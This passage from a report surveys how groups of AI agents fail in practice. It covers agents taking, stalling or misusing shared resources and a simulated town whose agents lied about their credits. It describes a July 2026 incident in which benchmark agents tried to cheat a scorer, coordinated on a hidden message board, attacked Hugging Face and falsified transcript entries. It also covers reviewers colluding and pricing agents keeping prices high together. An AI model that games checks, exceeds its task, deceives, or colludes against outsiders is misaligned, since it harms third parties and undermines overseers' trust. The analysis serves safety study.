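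The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, more than enough to match the single agent. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and the document alone added 15. The two changes seem to work differently. Teams with a safety lead tested and repaired the program more, while the document didn't affect how much the coders tested but apparently made them more cautious in their own parts. On the news task, the two changes together added 8.5 points, less than the single agent's advantage of about 12, and the safety lead alone added almost nothing.

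Appointing a safety lead is easy when one company runs all the agents, but much harder when they belong to different people.

### One agent for each user

Language models depleted simulated fisheries and pastures in GovSim, a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues that measured success by the payoffs of a game. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) moved the problem to settings people might encounter at work or when ordering dinner, and measured whether users got what they needed.

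The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings. In each, several users wanted something from a resource that could not satisfy them all. Sometimes a single agent, the coordinator, served every user, and sometimes each user had a separate agent that could exchange messages with the others. The table gives the results for two of the five models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5: separate agents / coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents / coordinator |
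|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
| Group meal order or trip booking | One user's special request honoured | About half as often as the coordinator | About half as often as the coordinator |

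Separate agents did worse in all four settings, for different reasons.

The computing budget looks most like the booking site. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, from a budget of 100 million. Many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. Groups also used much of the budget on jobs they never finished.

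Models differed in how often they interfered with other users' work. Agents built on the GPT models and on Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's score would reward the interference.

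In the clinic, each caller had an agent, and fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody's routine appointment. When each patient explained everything in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents succeeded in 93% of cases and the coordinator in 97%. When the same facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents succeeded in only 57%, while the coordinator still succeeded in 93%. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's agents missed in these harder scenarios, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, so missing information doesn't explain all of the failures. Often that agent had booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

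Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In the clinic setting, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time without a message channel and 69.5% with one. Agents without the channel could still read shared notes about patients, which may have been enough. In the computing setting, which had no such notes, removing the channel cut Opus 5's score from 30% to 7%.

The meal and travel bookings failed largely because of bad timing. One user would make a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's context (the text it was working from) in only 47–67%. The agent had often placed the order with messages still unread. How the software delivered messages made this mistake easy, so its frequency is weak evidence about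 other booking systems.

### Remedies that fit one setting and not another

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but few of the remedies worked in other settings. For the computing budget, adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others raised scores at every group size. When this lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight users scored higher than the coordinator, but groups of sixteen did not. For the bookings, letting only a lead check out made no difference. Opus 5 honoured the request in 47% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated those runs without the change. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

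In the clinic, the researchers improved the agents' instructions, telling them to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This failure was therefore avoidable even with a separate agent for each patient. The result doesn't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator, because the coordinator had not received these instructions.

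All of these remedies work only if someone can instruct every agent or change the software the agents share. A clinic can do that for its own booking system, but nobody can do it for every buyer and seller in an open market.

### Choosing among offers

In 2025, Bansal and colleagues released Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for businesses and deal with the businesses' own agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers only when the search system showed them the right businesses, and results got much worse as the market grew.

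The buying agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, "regardless of quality", according to *The internet of agents will make or break democracy*'s summary of Microsoft's work. Bansal and colleagues estimated that a fast reply gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did.

Suppose one seller replies in one second with an offer worth $10 to the buyer, and another replies in three seconds with an offer worth $15. Waiting two more seconds would gain the buyer $5. Not waiting is a small mistake for each buyer's agent, but if many agents make it, the second seller has a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better offers. Over time, customers may face a market full of quick, mediocre sellers.

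The experiment measured the choices of 2025 models and did not test for this longer-term effect. Newer models may be more patient. The bias looks easier to correct than most of the failures above. A developer could require the agent to collect several offers before it accepts one, much like the rule that made agents read their messages before checkout.

### A simulated society

Most of these experiments end when a task is finished. In *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI announced a platform for watching agents over weeks. Angelo (2026) described the platform's first results in a May Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. The original study is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

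Five simulated towns each had ten agents, more than 40 locations, and live real-world news and weather. Agents could talk, trade, vote on laws and keep diaries. They needed resources to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software let agents steal, punch each other and burn buildings down. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. Each run lasted up to 15 days.

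| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 237 | 3 | 12 |

The amount of crime did not determine which towns survived. Gemini's town had the most crime, but all of its agents survived. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they neglected their own survival and were all dead after about a week. Grok's town died out within four days.

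The deception figures complicate the Fortune headline. An agent in the Claude town would announce that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, and ask several others for one credit each, when it still had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other town, and found them only by comparing agents' claims with the town's accounts. If they had counted only thefts and assaults, they would have found no wrongdoing in the Claude town.

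Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes when grouped only with each other, but the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the all-Grok town collapsed so early that its rate comes from a few chaotic days. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three. If copies of one model in one town can differ that much, a difference between towns may come from a few unusual agents. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad patterns, but report numbers from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models and warn against treating the results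 as a ranking.

A language model may also treat a town as a game if the town has a tool for punching people. The agents had clear instructions not to use the tool, so their crimes show that written rules failed to restrain some models, but the crimes are weaker evidence of what the same models would do with a company's bank account.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents attacked a real company. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to be isolated from the rest. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of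 six days.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

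The trouble started with unsolvable tasks. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to trick the automatic scorer. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject the cheat, so they kept searching. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the cheat and received full marks.

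METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the scorer worked than for the answers to their tasks. Hundreds of agents thus attacked a company because of a false belief that none of them had corrected, even though they constantly shared information.

One agent soon became the group's orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. The agent that started the board had passed its notes to this newer agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and went on to give out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the orchestrator. Agents also invented ways to claim a job and to pause or veto another agent's action. After a case of mistaken identity, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

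Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy", but it was not especially orderly. METR found that some agents overwrote each other's work, and that one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

Many agents sacrificed their own interests to help the group. An agent near the end of its budget might run an experiment that could ruin its own result, so that others could learn from it. Because the agents made these sacrifices for one another and the harm fell on outsiders, the incident is a case of collusion. It differs from the booking-site example, in which the services fail because none will give up a gain for the others.

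More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. The presence of other agents seems to have made it easier to take part in harm. In the sepsis experiment, agents instead overlooked harm because fixing it seemed to be another agent's job.

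Many of the agents in this incident were already trying to cheat when they found the board, so the incident does not prove that safe agents can form an unsafe group. The group gave them shared knowledge and many more agents to do the work, and METR believes that it reached some goals that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. But no comparison group of agents had the same impossible tasks without the board, so nobody knows how far single agents would have gone. One researcher also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but METR did not investigate this.

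METR's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the reviewers had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, though the falsified entries METR found were small tests.

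The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports similar group behaviour in another company's model. It says the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests.

### How far the results carry over

Researchers can find out why a group of agents failed by changing one thing and running the experiment again. Srinivasan and colleagues found this way that a safety lead helped and a reviewer didn't. But experiments can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Paliskara and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios where resources were scarce, and no person stepped in when an agent went wrong. In a real clinic, a receptionist might have noticed an urgent patient without an appointment. These conditions probably make groups of agents look worse than they would be in practice. However, almost none of the experiments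 included an attacker or a badly made agent from an unknown company, and leaving these out makes the groups look better than they would be.

Public incidents, by contrast, are real, but people hear much more about groups of agents that cause trouble than about those that work without problems. Large groups of agents can do excellent work. Paliskara and colleagues mention OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many agents produced that result together.

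The choice of model matters a great deal, as the interference with other users' jobs shows. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both their study and the one by Paliskara and colleagues came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Teams of agents from other companies may therefore have different problems.

Prompts can matter even more than how the agents are organized. In the clinic, switching from separate agents to a coordinator raised Opus 5's success rate by about 14 points, while better instructions raised it by 25. Much smaller changes to prompts can also have large effects. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between shared resources and could complete at most eight jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol's groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when a different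 number was added to each agent's prompt, but fell to 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number.

The two kinds of numbered prompt led to almost the same overall share of requests for each resource, but the requests were spread differently within each group. Agents that saw the same number presumably crowded onto the same resource, while different numbers gave otherwise identical agents a reason to split up. This is a small case of correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice at once because they share models, data or instructions. Different numbers also helped Gemini's groups, but not Claude Haiku's, whose agents all chose the same resource whatever the prompt.

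Group size is the hardest factor to study. One pass through 74 of the clinic's scenarios with Opus 5 used about 3.4 billion tokens. The largest groups in the clinic had 52 agents, while about 1,200 agents used the board in July. Some problems already changed between four agents and sixteen, as most of the agents stopped taking part and the lead lost its advantage over the coordinator.

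## Can AI services be relied on to check one another, or will they collude?

When many AI services work together, some can review the others' work before it takes effect. A company might use one service to approve payments and three more to look for fraud in them. This could make a distributed system safer than a single large AI system that has to check itself. But reviewers add little if they all overlook the same faults, and they can do harm if they help hide a fault from the people relying on them.

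### Why collusion might be fragile

In chapter 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler considered "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. He assumed they were far more intelligent than people and might give deceptive answers to pursue their own goals. People would want such systems to check one another's answers, but the usual objection is that the checkers would cooperate with the deceiver. Drexler replied that such cooperation depends on conditions that designers control.

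| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The plan works even if some refuse to join | The plan fails unless everyone joins |
| Participants have similar histories and goals | Participants differ, and some have opposing goals |
| They decide repeatedly and can see one another's actions | Each decides once, and most actions are hidden |
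| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He thought good engineering would favour the conditions that disrupt collusion anyway. A developer would have several different systems propose solutions to get better answers, and would add a variety of critics to catch bad ones. Any one of these critics could expose a deception. Each system could be a fixed copy with no memory of earlier questions and only the information its task required. A critic then could not predict whether the others would also stay silent, or whether it would ever get anything in return for its own silence.

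A footnote in Drexler's report considers a harder case, in which isolated systems are intelligent enough to infer that others like them exist and to cooperate without communicating. Drexler answered that such systems would also infer that some critics were unlike them and had opposing roles, so deception would be too risky. This answer depends on the critics really being different. If a company fills every role with copies of one model, each copy can correctly infer that the others are like itself.

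The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that having many agents offers little protection by itself. Nearly all of the agents involved shared a model and a message board, and the attack could go ahead without the agents that stayed out. The incident doesn't test Drexler's design, because nobody had set these agents up to criticize one another.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about 10 of every 10,000 faults get through. If they always miss the same faults, 1,000 get through, because the second and third checkers catch nothing the first one missed.

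Even a small overlap matters. Suppose that 1% of faults are invisible to all three checkers, and that each checker independently misses about 9.1% of the rest, so that it still misses 10% overall. The share that gets through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107.

That is about 107 faults out of 10,000, more than ten times as many as if the checkers were fully independent. Ten checkers would still miss 100. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each one's error rate is still 10%.

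The same calculation applies to collusion. If each critic has a 90% chance of going along with a deception, ten critics that decide independently will all go along 35% of the time, and fifty will do so only 0.5% of the time. Fifty copies that always decide alike, however, will all go along 90% of the time.

Errors by real language models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of about 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. This comparison probably exaggerates what the models have in common, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The figures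 also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how many faults a pair of checkers would miss.

Buying checkers from different companies may not help much. Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about 7 percentage points in the first set and 2 in the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

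The researchers also had some models grade other models' answers, as developers often do in evaluations of AI systems. The judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same developer.

In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had nothing in common, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because the firms were all filling the same job and some applicants suited it better. But an applicant learned much less from a second firm's rejection than if the firms had judged independently.

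These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern has continued, they share more of the mistakes they do make. Giving a checker different evidence may therefore help more than using a model from a different company. In the simulated towns described earlier, researchers did not discover that Claude agents were lying about their credits until they compared the agents' claims with the town's accounts.

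### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

In a competitive market, sellers act as a check on one another, because a seller that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper one. But markets often have the conditions that Drexler thought would help collusion. There may be only a few sellers, they set prices repeatedly, and each can see what the others charge.

Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns 15 that day, but the other then cuts too and both earn 6 a day from then on. The first seller gains 5 once and loses 4 on every later day. If it values each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, the later losses add up to 4δ/(1 − δ). This is more than the gain of 5 when δ is more than 5/9, so a reasonably patient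 seller keeps its price high.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this kind of behaviour by trial and error. Two programs sold competing products, each choosing from 15 prices. They used Q-learning, a method in which each program keeps a table of scores. The table held a score for each price the program could charge next, given each pair of prices the two might have charged in the last period, which made 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. Each score estimated the total profit that would follow, with later profits counting for less.

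In each period, a program went through three steps:

1. It found the row for last period's two prices and chose the price with the highest score. Sometimes it chose at random instead, almost always at first and then less and less often.
2. It received a profit, which depended on both sellers' new prices.
3. It updated the score of the price it had chosen. In the researchers' main setting, the new score was 0.85 × the old score + 0.15 × (the profit + 0.95 × the best score in the next row).

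The last term makes retaliation matter. If a price cut wins customers now but leads the rival to cut its price in the next period, the best score in the next row will be low, which lowers the score for cutting. A program can thus learn to avoid price cuts without being told to and without exchanging messages.

In the main setting, the programs earned 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in response. In most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it more than 95% of the time, typically by 3–4%.

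The high prices seem to have depended on the programs' ability to retaliate, rather than on a failure to learn how to compete. Removing their memory of past prices, so that they could not retaliate, eliminated most of the extra profit. Making the programs much less patient also reduced it to 16%. With three sellers the extra profit was 64%, and with four it was still 56%.

### Objections, and what language models changed

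The programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle down, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that prices began to rise much earlier.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that firms could not wait that long, and that the result requires competitors to adopt the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative the researchers tried earned more. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software so closely. The researchers see no reason yet for authorities to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where people use them to carry out a cartel or write them with that intention.

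Language models largely remove the objection about learning time, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for only 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of retaliation or of the competitor being an AI system. The agents could not message each other, yet they consistently priced above the competitive level.

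Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One version ended by repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that lowering the price usually increases sales. Both led to high prices, but under the first the sellers earned close to monopoly profits.

Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Concern about price wars therefore explains some of the high prices, but the effect is too small to explain them fully. GPT-4 is now old, but the researchers found high prices again with GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

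The objection that collusion requires sellers to be few and alike has held up better. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
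| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |

Much of this fits Drexler's list, since larger numbers, different goals and hidden actions all weakened collusion. But three agents kept prices higher than two did, and a difference in ability barely helped customers. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A company that uses a strong model and a weaker one to check each other should not assume that their difference in ability will prevent collusion.

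How a company connects a model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. This strongly encourages undercutting, and most older algorithms they tested eventually came down to competitive prices. Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. When they instead worked from summaries and set a pricing plan for 25 periods at a time, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other undercut it just enough to win customers, and both prices stayed well above cost.

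Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues report that Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations found higher margins only where all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this, because a station with better forecasts should gain whatever its neighbours use. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. This is weaker evidence of collusion, since AI may just help a firm find out how much its customers will pay. Both studies concern AI pricing in general rather than language models in particular. Several airlines have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but in January 2026 Keppo and colleagues judged language-model pricing too recent to have produced much public data.

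### Competition law without an agreement

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between sellers, and some AI agents leave evidence of such agreements. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that the model later wrote, "my pricing coordination worked". An investigator could read those messages, but if no person had asked for the plan, it would still be hard to decide whose intention they expressed.

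The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment exchanged no messages. If two real shops used these agents, a court would find that each owner had separately asked for good long-run profits. The owners might also have checked beforehand whether the agents would collude. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, it answered that it would not.

A court can't infer collusion from high prices alone, because a seller may have chosen them independently. Nor can it treat a quick response to a rival's price cut as suspicious, since competing sellers also respond this way, even though the same response kept prices high in Calvano and colleagues' market. Unlike investigators of human cartels, investigators of AI sellers could rerun the software, force a price cut and watch what follows. Bichler and colleagues warn that such audits must cover how a company deploys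 its agent as well as the model and the prompt.

Authorities have so far had more success finding something that competitors share. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports that approach. The support is indirect, because limiting what one seller knows about its rival's past prices, as they did, is different from stopping competitors from pooling private data.

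In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the department, told companies that they must understand how their pricing technology works. Fish and colleagues quote him as saying, "'The model did it' is not compliance." In June, California drivers filed a proposed class action alleging that petrol station operators, including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP, used an AI pricing tool to raise prices illegally, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

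Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms to abuse a dominant position, including one that several firms hold together, and it applies even if the firms have no agreement. In September 2026 the European Commission adopted guidelines under which shared pricing algorithms can help to show that firms hold such a position together, according to *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion. But the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, and two sellers can keep prices high without doing that. If the sellers also use separate software and share no private data, neither the guidelines nor the approach in the RealPage case offers an obvious way to stop them.

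## How can fast, similar decisions disrupt markets and banks?

If many traders sell at the same moment, prices can collapse before enough buyers arrive. This can happen even when each sale makes sense for the seller and the sellers don't collude or even know about one another. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs were already reacting to one another faster than people could follow, long before language models existed.

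### The flash crash of 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the day. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Since the morning, the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from almost $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

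At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell. Among the buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. |
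| 2:41–2:44 | The high-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them to reduce their risk. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds. |
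| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares, some of which have traded at absurd prices, are back near their earlier values. |

The selling program and the high-frequency traders reinforced each other. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a quiet minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no more investors want to own the contracts than before. This way of selling assumes that the market can absorb more when volume is higher. That is reasonable on most days, but here much of the volume came from traders getting rid of what they had just bought. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using people and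 several programs that considered price and time.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 from the program, while investors increasing their holdings bought only about 50,000. By 2:45, the orders waiting to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The five-second halt gave buyers time to return. The program kept selling afterward, and sold its remaining contracts, about 40,000, over the next few minutes while the price rose. The market could therefore absorb sales of this size when enough buyers were present.

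A second collapse, in individual shares, had a different cause: many firms' trading systems paused at once. As prices fell, the systems reached internal limits and stopped so that people could check whether the data were right. Pausing protected each firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers. The only remaining orders were often placeholders at prices nobody expected to trade at. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

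*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that the most active high-frequency traders, 16 accounts out of more than 15,000, did not change their trading pattern when prices collapsed. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. A test on an ordinary day would have shown the same behaviour without showing that it could worsen a crash.

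The trigger remains disputed. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the firm's sales made up less than 9% of trading during the period when it was selling. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that the orders contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The dispute is more about who started the fall than about how the programs amplified it.

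### Speed and similarity

Decisions during the crash were both fast and similar. Speed and similarity cause different kinds of damage, and a market can have either without the other.

Suppose that N traders each place an order, positive for buying and negative for selling. Each order has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, which is roughly its typical size. The correlation between any two orders, r, measures their similarity. It is 0 if the orders are independent and 1 if they are always identical.

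The variance of the total order flow is the square of its standard deviation. Each trader contributes s², which makes N s² altogether. There are also N(N − 1) ways to pair one trader with another, and each contributes r s². The total is therefore

N s² + N(N − 1) r s² = N s² (1 + (N − 1) r).

If each of 1,000 independent traders has net purchases with standard deviation s, the standard deviation of their total is about 32s, because most purchases and sales cancel out. If the correlation between each pair of traders is 0.3, it rises to about 548s. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 105s, more than triple the figure for independent traders, though anyone comparing two of these traders would probably conclude they were unrelated.

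Correlation between traders' orders can make a sharp price drop much more likely. Suppose that the orders follow a bell curve and that prices drop sharply when net selling exceeds 100s. This happens about 0.08% of the time if the traders are independent, but about 43% of the time if their orders have a correlation of 0.3. Adding traders doesn't solve the problem. Doubling their number raises the standard deviation of net orders by only about 41% if they are independent, but almost doubles it at a correlation of 0.3.

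Fast decisions are most dangerous when they are also similar. Suppose that 1,000 people all decide to sell one share, and that 50 buyers arrive each minute. If the sellers spread their sales over 20 minutes, each finds a buyer. If they all sell in the first minute, 950 of them find none, and the price has to fall. But if 1,000 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, they can all act in the same minute and the typical imbalance is only about 32 shares, which the 50 buyers could cover.

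Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data may react to news in similar ways. A flaw the models share, or false information planted for them to read, could then affect the whole market, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Ordinary software already carries the risk that one fault will disrupt many organisations at once. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that did so in 2024. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden argued that authorities should consider it more likely than before that several financial firms will be unable to operate at the same time.

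The correlation r among real AI traders is unknown and probably not constant. Agents that react differently to most news may react alike in a panic, so a correlation measured in a calm month could be a poor guide to a crisis.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Decisions can become similar through herding, in which investors ignore their private information and copy what others do. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 herding experiment, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with four language models.

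In the experiment, an asset turns out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader can receive a private signal, white or blue. White suggests that the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests that it is worth 0. The signals are right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and see what earlier traders did. The first trader to see white values the asset at 70 and buys it for 50.

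In one version of the market, everybody knows that each trade reflects a real signal. The first purchase therefore raises the price to 70. If the next trader sees blue, the two signals cancel out and the asset seems worth only 50, so this trader sells. Traders always do best by following their own signals, and each trade adds information to the price.

In a second version, the price changes more slowly because whoever sets it thinks there is only a 15% chance that any trader has received real news. After two purchases in a row, the price is only about 58. A trader who has received a signal knows that there is news, so this trader would value the asset at about 84 based on the two purchases alone, and at about 69 after also seeing a blue signal. Buying is therefore profitable even though the trader's own signal points the other way. Once traders reason like this, their purchases no longer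 reveal what they privately know.

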